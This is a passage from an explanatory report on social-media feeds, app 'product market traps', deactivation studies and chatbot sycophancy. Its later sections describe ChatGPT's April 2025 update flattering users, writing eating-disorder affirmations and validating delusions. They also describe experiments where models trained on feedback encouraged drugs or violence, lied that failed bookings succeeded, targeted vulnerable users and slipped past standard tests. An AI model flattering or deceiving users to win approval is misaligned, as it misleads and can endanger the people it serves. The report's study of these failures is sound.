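Milli and colleagues also simulated a feed based on what users said they wanted. From the twenty or so posts that each participant had rated, they kept the ten that the person most wanted to see, so the feed was bound to score well on stated preference. It was also less angry, less partisan and less hostile than the engagement-based feed. But it was less partisan almost entirely because it dropped posts from the other political side, and less hostile because it contained fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as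 common in both feeds.

People's considered wishes may therefore conflict with an external standard, such as being well informed or fair to opponents. Milli and colleagues avoided much of this problem with a small adjustment. When several posts tied on stated preference, they favored those less hostile to the other side instead of choosing at random. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing people more posts from their own side.

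These simulations drew on only about twenty posts per person, half of them picked by the engagement algorithm, so a platform with millions of posts might find civil ones from the other side that people would welcome. The participants were younger than Twitter users in general and more likely to be Democrats. It is also unclear whether the reactions last. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment by Guess and colleagues on Facebook and Instagram, who found that the ranking algorithms had no significant effect on users' hostility towards the other side over periods of up to three months.

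Dissatisfied Twitter users could switch to the chronological feed, but they then lost ranking for all posts, including the non-political ones, where it worked reasonably well. Platforms could do better by ranking posts according to what users say they want, but they seldom have enough survey answers to do so.

### Willing users of an app they wish did not exist

An app can leave people worse off even if they use it with self-control and never see an unwelcome post. Someone who joins Instagram because all their friends are on it may be making a sensible choice, and may still wish that none of them had it. To measure how common this is among American college students, Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues (2024), in *When Product Markets Become Collective Traps*, surveyed 707 students about TikTok in July 2023, including 371 users, and 260 about Instagram in August and September, including 235 users.

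The researchers first asked students how much money they would need to deactivate their accounts for four weeks while everyone else stayed. To encourage honest answers, they explained that a computer would draw a random payment for one student at each university. If the payment was higher than the student's price, the student would deactivate and receive the full payment. A student who overstated their price therefore could not raise the payment, and might miss an offer they would have accepted.

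Next, the researchers asked students to name that price again, assuming all the other participating students at the university had also been asked to deactivate. Finally, they asked what students would pay, or need to be paid, to have every participant deactivate, including themselves.

| Four weeks without the app | Average TikTok user | Average Instagram user |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving alone | needs $55 | needs $47 |
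| Leaving after others have been asked to | needs $39 | needs $37 |
| Everyone leaving together | would pay $24 | would pay $6 |

The price drops from the first row to the second because the apps are less useful when fewer friends are on them, which is an ordinary network effect. The last row is more surprising. About nine in ten users wanted to be paid to quit on their own, but 60 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users would have been better off, by their own valuation, if the app had vanished from their campus.

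Both answers can be sensible. Suppose the average TikTok user's welfare is zero when nobody on campus has the app. Using TikTok along with everyone else puts them at −$24. They would need $55 to quit while everyone else stayed, so quitting alone without payment would put them at −$79, and they stay. An economist who applied revealed preference would record a benefit of $55, which accurately measures what this person gains by staying. But that figure compares using TikTok with being left out, and being left out is so unpleasant because the app exists. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap and compare it to a Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each person's best choice leads to a result that everyone likes less.

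*Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026), a later policy brief on the same experiment, reports why people stay on an app they would like to see gone. Fear of missing out was the main reason for 76 per cent of such users on Instagram and 40 per cent on TikTok. People who weren't on the apps were even keener to be rid of them. Among students who didn't use TikTok, 83 per cent would have paid to have it deactivated on their campus.

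Dislike of technology companies or something odd about the questions could have produced the same answers. To check, the researchers also ran the survey on map and navigation apps. Users valued the existence of these apps highly, and only 5 per cent said they would prefer a world without them.

A/B tests can't reveal a trap of this kind. People are trapped because everyone else is on the app, and that doesn't change when a company tests a feature on some of its users. A feature that made absent friends feel more left out could raise both usage and the price people would demand to leave, while making the whole campus worse off. Bursztyn and colleagues think companies have an incentive to build such features. Their example is the iPhone, which shows texts from other makes of phone in green bubbles. The stigma of green bubbles may sell iPhones without making them any better.

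The remedies that might help with temptation or an unwelcome feed don't help here either. A student who sets a strict time limit on Instagram misses out while others keep using it. Even getting everyone to leave one app may not be enough if they all move to another. In *Measuring Markets for Network Goods*, Bursztyn, Gentzkow and colleagues (2025) compared a proposed US ban on TikTok with a single user deactivating, and found that people valued other social apps substantially more under the ban. Some of the pressure to be on TikTok might therefore shift to its rivals.

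### How firm are the students' valuations?

The dollar figures deserve some caution. Only 57 per cent of TikTok users and 46 per cent of Instagram users were willing to take part in the deactivation study, and those who declined seem to have liked the apps more. Among Instagram users, 39 per cent of those who declined said they would prefer a world without the app, compared with 57 per cent of those who agreed to take part. The surveys took place during the summer holidays, when students may depend more on social media to keep in touch.

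The collective offer was also less realistic than the individual one. The researchers said they would carry it out only if they recruited more than two thirds of the students at a university, but the survey company's panel covered an average of 7 per cent. Students asked about Instagram still put the chance of its happening at about 45 per cent. Those who thought it more likely placed a more negative value on the app, which suggests that students' doubts about the offer led the study to underestimate the trap.

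The survey's two measures also give opposite answers about which app is worse. By the money measure, 60 per cent of TikTok users wanted the app gone, against 46 per cent of Instagram users. When the researchers asked whether people would prefer to live in a world without the app, 33 per cent of TikTok users said yes, against 57 per cent of Instagram users. A large share of users are in the trap on either measure, but the study can't establish which app traps more of them.

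### What happens when people quit

A defender of social media can reasonably point to the $55 and $47 that students wanted for giving up these apps for a month. They could have quit for free, but they wanted about $2 a day to do it, and Bursztyn and colleagues say their figures are in line with earlier estimates. The demand for time limits also doesn't show that people would be better off without the apps. Someone can sensibly refuse $40 to give up Instagram for a month and also pay $4 for help using it less, because quitting also takes away what they value, such as messages from close friends, while a time limit removes the use they value least.

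But these prices depend on people's predictions of how they would feel without the app. Researchers can check the predictions by paying people to quit and asking them afterwards how they felt. The largest such study, *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025), reports experiments with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users before the US presidential election of 2020. The researchers offered 27 per cent of them $150 to stay off the platform for six weeks, and paid the others $25 to stay off for only the first week. Researchers at Meta, which owns both platforms, worked on the study, but the independent academics had the final say over the analysis and the text.

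Welfare in this study means emotional state, measured by how often people had felt happy, depressed or anxious over the past four weeks. Staying off Facebook improved it by 0.060 standard deviations, and staying off Instagram by 0.041. These effects are small, amounting on average to about 4 people in 100 saying they felt happy "often" instead of "sometimes". By comparison, psychological treatments such as cognitive behavioural therapy and mindfulness improve well-being by about 0.27 standard deviations on average. The Instagram result is no longer statistically significant once the researchers adjust for the number of outcomes they tested.

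Most people who quit went on scrolling elsewhere, so the small average effects don't show that scrolling is nearly harmless. Those who left Facebook spent 37 minutes a day less on it, but their total time on phone apps fell by only 9 minutes. Those who left Instagram spent 20 minutes a day less on it and moved all of that time to other apps. In effect, the experiment mainly compared Facebook and Instagram with TikTok, YouTube, web browsers and other apps.

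Some people may also be affected more strongly than the average suggests. Women aged 18 to 24 who left Instagram improved by 0.111 standard deviations, while no other group defined by age and sex showed a clear effect from leaving it. The researchers hadn't planned this comparison, and the differences between the groups could be due to chance, so the result is tentative. They found no sign that heavy users gained more than light ones, which is evidence against the idea that harm grows steadily with time spent. They also warn against generalising, since fewer than 1 per cent of the people Meta invited completed the experiment.

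Quitting also had drawbacks. *The Effects of Facebook and Instagram on the 2020 Election* (Allcott and Gentzkow, 2024) reports that, in the same experiments, people who left either platform took less part in politics, mainly online. Those who left Facebook also knew less about general news, though they may have believed less misinformation too. For someone who thinks being informed is part of a good life, these losses count against a slight improvement in mood.

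Students wanted $47 to give up Instagram for four weeks while others kept using it, so they evidently expected to be worse off without it. Yet people who gave it up for six weeks felt, if anything, slightly better. The two groups differed, and the second included only people willing to leave for $25 a week. Even so, people may overestimate how much they will miss. Bursztyn and colleagues allow for this, saying that the harm of being left out could be real or could come from misperception. If it comes from misperception, a month away might free some people from the trap by showing them that they miss less than they expected.

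Alternatively, people may predict their feelings well enough but want things from Instagram that questions about happiness or anxiety don't measure, such as hearing about a party or keeping up with a cousin. Researchers could test the two explanations by asking people to name their price again after a month away. If people had overestimated how much they would miss Instagram, the price should fall.

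These deactivation experiments don't show what would happen if everyone quit, because each participant's friends were still on the platform. Braghieri, Levy and Makarin studied the opposite change, Facebook's arrival at American colleges in 2004 and 2005, when many students at the same college could join at about the same time. They found that it worsened students' mental health. That result could include harm to students who never joined, which an experiment on individual quitters would miss. But Facebook in 2004 had no news feed, so the study is a limited guide to the effects of today's engagement-ranked feeds.

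## The ChatGPT update that flattered its users

A chatbot's developer can train it to write whatever users rate highly, whereas Twitter could only choose among posts that people had already written. In April 2025, OpenAI gave users' ratings a new role in training an update to ChatGPT. It began withdrawing the update three days after it finished releasing it.

The update changed GPT-4o, ChatGPT's default model. *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation, reports that the new version told users they were geniuses. When someone mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, it replied that the idea "has potential". More seriously, ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger and dizziness when a user pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them, according to a Bloomberg report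 cited in *The User Is Always… a Genius!*.

### How the update won its test

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the company trains such updates. Engineers first train the model on examples of good answers. The model then writes its own answers, and several reward signals score them on criteria such as whether they are correct, whether they are safe and whether users like them. The April update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations. Another change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of ChatGPT's answers.

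Engineers built many candidate versions, kept the few that scored best on tests of intelligence and safety, and compared those in an A/B test. The winner was a version staff called HH. Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that users preferred its answers and were more likely to come back to it daily. Retention had become an important measure at OpenAI by then. A spokesperson defended tracking it because "that shows ChatGPT is useful enough to come back to". This defense relies on the revealed preference assumption.

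The A/B test was a poor check on the training because the two relied on some of the same evidence. OpenAI's A/B tests count thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. If users give flattery a thumbs-up, their ratings raise a flattering model's reward during training and then its score in the test. Asking users a week later whether the advice had helped might have produced a different result.

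OpenAI's Model Behavior team, which is responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH by hand and thought it felt off. A member of the team told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and validated users in over-the-top language.

Accounts differ on how clearly the team warned its managers. OpenAI wrote that nobody had explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, and that some testers were more worried about a change in tone and style. But three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. If the team expressed only vague unease, launching HH was an ordinary misjudgement, close to the honest error in Kleinberg's model, but if it named the fault, managers released a version that their own specialists had told them was sycophantic.

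OpenAI's managers chose good numbers over a few people's impressions, which the company has since called "the wrong call". Its pre-launch checks did not include a test for sycophancy, although its published rules for the model discouraged the behaviour. Anthropic, a competitor, had developed such a test in 2022.

### How a change of weights can reverse what a model learns

In its early assessment, OpenAI concluded that the changes had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a user asks for an opinion on a weak business plan, and training combines the main signal with user ratings. An honest answer gets 0.8 on the main signal and 0.4 on user ratings, while a flattering answer gets 0.5 and 0.9.

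If user ratings carry a share w of the total weight, the combined scores are:

Honest answer = 0.8(1 − w) + 0.4w = 0.8 − 0.4w

Flattering answer = 0.5(1 − w) + 0.9w = 0.5 + 0.4w

The two are equal when 0.8w = 0.3, so flattery wins once ratings carry more than 37.5 per cent of the weight.

| Weight on user ratings | Honest answer | Flattering answer |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 30% | 0.68 | 0.62 |
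| 35% | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| 40% | 0.64 | 0.66 |

Now suppose the weight starts at 25 per cent and engineers make three changes, each of which happens to add 5 points. Anyone who tests one change alone sees the weight rise to 30 per cent and the honest answer still win. With all three changes in place, the weight is 40 per cent and the flattering answer wins, although nobody decided to reward flattery.

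At 40 per cent, the flattering answer scores only 0.02 higher, but training keeps favouring whichever answer scores higher, so a small difference can eventually produce a lot of flattery. A real model answers many kinds of questions, and the gap between the scores is different for each, so it would not start flattering on all of them at once. It would start where the truth is least welcome, or where the main signal penalises flattery least. OpenAI has not given the real weights in its posts on the update, so nobody outside the company can say how close the earlier versions were to the point where flattery scores higher.

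### A rollback to another flattering version

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Complaints started at once. Late on Sunday night the company changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before each conversation, to reduce the flattery. On Monday 28 April it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first explanation, blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weigh long-term satisfaction heavily. OpenAI's second post added that the company would test for sycophancy, and that personality problems could now block a launch even if the A/B test results looked good.

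The public objected to a version that test users had liked, probably in part because a thumbs-up applies to a single answer. Praise is pleasant the first time, but a user who gets it for every question starts to notice that it means nothing. The complaints also came from people whom Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe as OpenAI's most vocal users, some of whom were soon baiting the model into ridiculous replies to post online. Many of ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users may have enjoyed HH or noticed no difference. OpenAI learned from the complaints that its product was embarrassing, but not how the update had affected most users.

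The version OpenAI restored, called GG, dated from late March and was sycophantic too. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. But GG was better than its predecessors at mathematics, science and coding, and OpenAI accepted its sycophancy to keep those gains, which benefited users as well as the company. This decision is harder to explain as a mistake than the launch of HH, because by then OpenAI knew about the flattery.

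Users' approval had shaped GPT-4o long before the HH update. In a Wall Street Journal article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima, people involved in the training said that researchers had shown users millions of pairs of slightly different answers and trained updates on the ones they chose. They also said that colleagues credited GPT-4o with big jumps in daily users in 2024 and 2025. The thumbs-up signal therefore strengthened an existing influence, which may be why returning to the previous version did not remove the problem.

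OpenAI knew much more about what users liked than about what was happening to them. It had run one study of users' emotional well-being, with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but it was not yet searching conversations for signs of distress. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine went to hospital, three died, and several families have sued. In one case ChatGPT told an accountant he was living in a simulated reality, and in another it told a corporate recruiter he had invented a formula that would break the internet.

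These cases are strong evidence that long, validating conversations can accompany serious harm. We can't tell from them how common such harm was or how many of the crises would have happened anyway, and HH was available too briefly to account for most of them. After August 2025, OpenAI examined a sample of conversations and estimated that 0.07 per cent of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. Without a matching figure for people who don't use ChatGPT, or for the months when GG was the default, the estimate doesn't establish whether the chatbot was making anyone ill.

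### Does training on approval usually produce flattery?

A single bad release could be an accident. But if training on approval tends to produce flattery, any company that trains this way should expect the same problem. Researchers had been looking for such a tendency since well before HH.

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) tested five assistants from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta and found sycophancy in all of them. Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98 per cent of questions when the user challenged it. To find out whether human ratings were partly responsible, the researchers analysed 15,000 pairs of answers that people had compared for Anthropic. Agreeing with the user's beliefs was one of the best predictors of which answer people preferred. But no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by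 more than about 6 percentage points, and people also favoured truthful answers.

Developers usually train a second model to imitate these human choices and use its scores as a reward signal. Sharma and colleagues tested the one used for Claude 2 on common misconceptions. It scored a persuasive answer that agreed with the user above a bare correction in 95 per cent of cases. A correction that explained why the user was wrong usually beat the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45 per cent of the time. Much of flattery's advantage in this test therefore came from being better written, and a developer could reduce it by teaching models to write better corrections. Training on the scores increased some kinds of sycophancy but not others.

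Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues at Meta (2026) point out in *From Preference Data to Personalization* that agreeing with a user is a fault only when the user is wrong or the matter is doubtful. They examined three collections of human ratings. In all three, raters more often preferred the more agreeable answer, by margins of 10.6, 8.6 and 1.5 percentage points, and the user often deserved the agreement.

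Averages like these combine groups of raters that differ widely. When a user had made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, the margin in favour of agreement was 23.4 points on Chatbot Arena, a public website where people vote between answers to their own questions. In ratings by annotators from five countries, who may have taken a more detached view, the margin was −2.3 points. People who press the thumbs-up button in ChatGPT are more like the Arena's voters, since they are also judging answers to their own questions. Bhattacharjee and colleagues also found that putting a profile of the user before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about 7 points across 14 models, which fits OpenAI's observation that ChatGPT's memory sometimes made the flattery worse.

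*Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against blaming sycophancy on training for approval. The study ran three sycophancy tests on three small models, using copies their developers had published from each stage of training. After learning from example answers, but before any preference training, the models already showed at least 92 per cent of the sycophancy they showed after preference training. Preference training raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points.

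A model can evidently learn to flatter without anyone rating its answers. Approval may still have shaped these three models indirectly, because developers often take their example answers from existing models, which may themselves have learned from ratings. The three models were also never trained on ratings from the public. The finding is compatible with OpenAI's account of the April update, in which a model that already tended to flatter lost some of what restrained it.

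In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024), Williams, Carroll and colleagues came closer to the ChatGPT case by training models directly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which came from other language models playing users. They started with a small Meta model that had already had safety training and behaved well in most of their scenarios. After each round of conversations, they trained it on the ratings, then ran another round.

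Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged users to take drugs or commit violence if that was what they wanted to hear. When ticket-booking software failed, the model told users that the booking had gone through, because they gave poor ratings when told of an error.

In another version, only 2 per cent of users rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise them from hints about their character and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sensible advice. An A/B test would be a bad way to catch this, since 98 per cent of users would be getting a good product. Standard tests of sycophancy often found little or no change in the trained models either, so a company that relied on them could miss the problem. The researchers also tried having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data. This stopped the lies about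 bookings, but the trained model then learned to talk people out of booking at all.

Williams and colleagues chose simulated users who would reward bad behaviour, so the experiment can't show how many real people would. That number seems less important, though, if 2 per cent of users is enough to produce the behaviour.

### What *Moloch's Bargain* found

In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) used ratings that were less obviously rigged. They asked two small open models, Qwen and Llama, to write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for real candidates and social media posts about news stories. The model wrote two versions of each text, and 20 simulated people with different life stories chose between them. El and Zou then trained the model on the version the majority preferred. In a second method, they also trained it to predict the simulated people's comments.

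After training, the model competed against its untrained version, and another AI system checked about a thousand outputs from each for false or misleading claims. These are the results for the second method.

| Task | Model | Contests won by trained model | Misleading outputs before | Misleading outputs after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
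| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

The trained models won more approval in every row, and in five of the six they also misled more often, even though they were instructed to stay truthful. The paper's summary gives the increases as relative changes, which makes them sound more dramatic. It reports a 14 per cent rise in deceptive marketing in Llama's sales pitches, which is about three more pitches in a thousand. The checker's counts for the untrained model varied by more than that from one run to the next. The summary also pairs this rise with a 6.3 per cent gain in sales, but that gain comes from the other training method. The 188.6 per cent rise in disinformation in Qwen's social media posts is much more reliable, with roughly 17 such posts in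 a thousand before training and 48 after.

Llama's posts, however, became both more popular and more accurate, so approval and honesty don't always conflict. El and Zou also repeated the experiment with simulated people described only by traits such as age and income. Approval rose again, and misleading sales pitches became more common on average, but election disinformation did not. What a model learns seems to depend a good deal on the audience it is trained to please.

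Simulated people may not respond as real people do, so El and Zou tested Llama's sales pitches on human participants. They preferred the trained model's version in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56.2 per cent, almost exactly as the simulation predicted. The gain in approval was real, but it might not last, since a customer who receives a phone case made of the wrong material can leave a bad review. El and Zou accept that real users might punish fabrication in ways their simulated ones could not.

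The paper attributes its results to market competition, but each model was trained on choices between two of its own drafts. A monopolist running A/B tests would do much the same thing. The experiment is evidence about the effects of selecting for approval, but it doesn't show whether competition makes them worse.

Together, these studies suggest that the HH update wasn't a freak accident, but they don't support the view that training on approval must produce a model that flatters. The risk is greatest when people rate the replies they receive and can't easily check what they've been told, as when someone asks ChatGPT about their marriage or business plan.

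### The users who wanted the old model back

In August 2025, OpenAI made GPT-5 the default. It was less validating than GPT-4o and pushed back against delusional thinking. Psychiatrists at Stanford University, working with the non-profit Common Sense Media, compared the two models and found GPT-5 better at detecting mental health problems. However, it still missed harmful patterns that built up over a long conversation.

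Many users hated GPT-5. They complained that it was cold, and some felt they had lost a friend. OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT at the same time, and paying customers objected so strongly that the company reversed the decision within 24 hours, according to Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models*. Some users wanted GPT-4o for reasons other than flattery. The software developer Simon Willison quoted one who relied on it for creative collaboration and roleplay, and who found it harder to work in the usual way with GPT-5.

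Others thought GPT-4o had changed their lives. A marketer in Arizona told the Wall Street Journal that it had talked him out of suicide and inspired him to repair his relationship with his parents. Testimony like this deserves some weight because it is a considered judgement about months of use rather than a rating given in the moment. But people misled by flattery will also praise the model, so we can't tell from testimony alone which people it helped.

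By mid-October, Altman was ready to accommodate the critics. He wrote that OpenAI had been able to "mitigate the serious mental health issues", and customers could now choose a personality for ChatGPT, such as "friendly". The same month Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in a message to all employees. Four employees described the message to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. Turley wrote that OpenAI faced "the greatest competitive pressure we've ever seen" and that the new, safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. The message linked to a list of goals, including a 5 per cent increase in daily active users by the end of the year.

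In January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. It said that only 0.1 per cent of users still chose the model each day and that newer models now had the qualities its fans liked. The figure understates demand, because GPT-4o was available only to paying customers, who had to select it from a menu for every new chat. Even so, 0.1 per cent could mean hundreds of thousands of people. People briefed on the decision told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI was also removing the model because it had found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain. More than 20,000 people signed petitions against the removal, but OpenAI went ahead.

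### How much did complaints correct?

On a favourable reading of this history, user complaints and OpenAI's response corrected the problem. Users complained about the bad update, and OpenAI withdrew it within days and published an unusually frank account of its mistakes. It later replaced GPT-4o with a safer model and finally retired it. A company that cared only about engagement would be unlikely to do that, because the old model had helped it grow and had a devoted following.

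The less favourable reading is that commercial pressure returned within six months, when the head of ChatGPT treated a safer model's weak appeal as an emergency. The evidence for this is suggestive but incomplete. A company can meet a target for daily users without flattering them, for example by making its product faster or more capable. A model can also be warm without being sycophantic, just as a warm friend can tell you that your plan is bad.

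Warmth and flattery may be hard to separate in training, though. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model using an AI judge whose scoring rules stressed values such as empathy and supportiveness. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rules that played down those values. The effect is modest, and the researchers deliberately picked values likely to produce it. Still, a developer who tries to restore warmth has to check for flattery too. Running the same sycophancy tests on each of OpenAI's later models, including over long conversations, would show whether they slipped back.

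The favourable reading seems right about HH and too generous about the rest. Complaints led OpenAI to remove flattery so crude that people could see it in a single reply, but not the milder kind in GG, which went back to hundreds of millions of people. GPT-4o remained the default until August. When users next complained in large numbers, they were asking for GPT-4o back, and OpenAI gave way even faster than in April. Public complaints, like thumbs-down ratings, reflect what people dislike, and in August many people disliked the safer model.

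The company responded more slowly to evidence of harm. Altman and other leaders received the first puzzling emails from users in March 2025, and OpenAI released the less validating model five months later. In between, it promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. Yet the goal employees described in October was a number of daily users, and HH had won its A/B test partly because people were more likely to come back to it every day.

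## Experiments on flattering advice: what users prefer and what it does to them

OpenAI's A/B test of its April 2025 update found that people came back to a flattering model more often, but it didn't measure how the flattery affected them. Experiments can measure both. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) found that people preferred flattering advice about their quarrels to critical advice, and that the flattering advice left them more certain they were right and less willing to make peace. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026) had a more reassuring result, finding that talking with a sycophantic chatbot made people's decisions less extreme.

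### How often chatbots take the user's side

Cheng and colleagues began by sending 11,587 messages to 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and three other developers. Another AI model judged the replies. The researchers then calculated an endorsement rate, the share of replies with a clear position that approved of what the user had done or planned to do.

On 3,027 everyday requests for advice, people endorsed the user's action 39 per cent of the time, and the models did so 48 per cent more on average. The paper's headline figure is 49 per cent more, but the paper doesn't make clear whether these increases are relative or in percentage points. The models' rate on these requests would be about 58 per cent if the increase is relative and 87 per cent if it is in percentage points. Percentage points seem more likely, because the paper's chart labels each model with its difference from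 the human rate.

Another 2,000 messages came from a Reddit forum called "Am I the Asshole", where people describe a dispute and readers vote on whether they were in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where the vote had gone against the poster, and the models sided with the poster in 51 per cent of them. That selection set the human rate at zero, though individual readers might still have sided with the poster. The remaining messages described harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto work, and the models endorsed 47 per cent of them.

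The Decoder, a technology news site, quotes GPT-4o's answer about someone who had hung their trash on a tree in a park without bins. GPT-4o called the person's intention to clean up "commendable" and said it was unfortunate that the park had no bins. The top-voted reply on Reddit explained that visitors to such a park are supposed to take their trash home.

OpenAI had removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT about six weeks before the paper appeared, so some of these figures describe models that people no longer use much. *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026) tests eleven closed models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It replays a conversation twice, changing only what the user says, which helps separate deference from ordinary variation in a model's answers. Each request is independent, so the test doesn't cover memory of past conversations, which can make flattery worse.

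### One conversation about a quarrel

Cheng and colleagues then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States, having registered their plans in advance. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in one of four disputes adapted from the Reddit forum. The researchers randomly gave each participant either a reply that approved of the person's behaviour or one that agreed with the Reddit voters.

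In the third experiment, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot in an eight-turn live chat. The researchers had set up the chatbot to either approve or disapprove of what the participant had done. The approving version endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models do.

The table shows how participants who received approval differed from those who received disapproval.

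| Experiment | Participants | Belief in being right | Willingness to repair the relationship |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined dispute, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | +62% | −28% |
| Imagined dispute, reply said to come from a person or an AI | 801 | +43% | −21% |
| Real dispute, live chat | 800 | +25% | −10% |

In the live chat, the differences were about one point on a seven-point scale for being right and half a point for repair. In letters to the other person in the dispute, 75 per cent of participants who had received disapproval apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50 per cent of those who had received approval. One possible reason is that the approving replies mentioned the other person's point of view less often.

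Participants nevertheless rated the approving replies 9 to 15 per cent higher in quality and said they were about 13 per cent more likely to return for similar advice. A company choosing between the two versions by ratings or retention would therefore pick the one that made people less willing to apologise.

Participants often called the approving model "objective" or "fair". In the experiment that measured perceived objectivity, approval had a stronger effect on people who thought their adviser was objective. When people mistake flattery for impartial advice, what they prefer on reflection is a poor guide to their welfare.

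The experiments also tested whether presentation could reduce the harm. A machine-like tone made no detectable difference to people's judgements of the dispute. People trusted a reply more if they believed a person, rather than an AI, had written it, but it influenced them no more. *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026) compared three kinds of label with no label and found that labels changed how people saw the AI but not how much it influenced them.

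It is unclear how much harm the flattery did. In the imagined disputes, flattery clearly moved people away from the Reddit voters' verdict, which serves as the standard. The live chat has no such standard. The researchers gave participants example conflicts and asked for similar ones, but nobody established who had been at fault, and some participants may have had nothing to apologise for. An apology may also do more for the other person than for the one who makes it. The study measured what people intended to do after a single session, so it doesn't show whether anyone's relationship suffered.

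### Flattery or the absence of criticism?

These experiments compare only approval with disapproval. Cheng and colleagues tried writing neutral replies, but found that people often took them as approval, so the experiments have no neutral condition. They also have no group that received no advice. Conlon and Schwardmann point out that the experiments therefore can't show how a sycophantic AI affects people compared with having no AI.

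Suppose, using invented numbers, that people would rate their willingness to apologise at 5 out of 7 without advice. If flattery lowers this to 4.8 and criticism raises it to 5.3, the experiment will find a difference of 0.5 points between the two groups, of which criticism caused 0.3.

Some evidence suggests that this is what happened. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up co-written by Cheng and Lee, compared a sycophantic chatbot with a neutral one, using a second pass through the model to remove validating language from the neutral one's replies. In an experiment with 1,099 people, discussing a conflict once with the sycophantic chatbot did not make them blame the other person more or consider that person's perspective less. In a longer trial, people who used a sycophantic chatbot felt more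 certain of their views than people who used one that challenged them, but not detectably more than people who used the neutral one.

Blaming someone is different from being unwilling to apologise to them, so this doesn't directly test the *Science* result. It does suggest that flattery left people's views roughly where a neutral reply would have, and that the critical chatbot changed their minds. If so, a sycophantic adviser still fails its users, because people who ask whether they were wrong sometimes need to hear that they were, but it mostly deprives them of a benefit rather than harming them.

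### Thirty decisions with a sycophantic adviser

Conlon and Schwardmann did include people who received no advice. In March 2026 they recruited 1,510 American adults and gave each of them ten decisions from a set of 30 that other economists had assembled. Participants might decide how much of $3 to send to a stranger, split $1,000 between a savings account and a stock fund, or estimate a tax bill. Most of the decisions involved real money.

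For each decision, participants first said which way they were leaning. The researchers then randomly assigned them to decide at once, chat for a few minutes with an ordinary chatbot, or chat with a more sycophantic one. Both chatbots ran on GPT-4o or GPT-5.2, and the only difference was that the sycophantic one had an extra instruction to help participants feel confident in their leaning and their reasons.

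The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic. On average, 62 per cent of the considerations it raised supported the participant's leaning, and the extra instruction increased this to 77 per cent.

The study's main measure is polarisation, the gap between the average decisions of people who leaned towards a high choice and those who leaned towards a low one. Without a chat, the gap was 1.03 standard deviations. After an ordinary chat, people who leaned high chose 0.113 lower and people who leaned low chose 0.103 higher, so the gap shrank by 0.216, or about a fifth. Few experts expected this. Of 249 researchers surveyed by Conlon and Schwardmann, 82 per cent predicted that a sycophantic chatbot would widen the gap.

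The extra flattery in the more sycophantic version cancelled the moderating effect, leaving the gap about as wide as it was without any chat.

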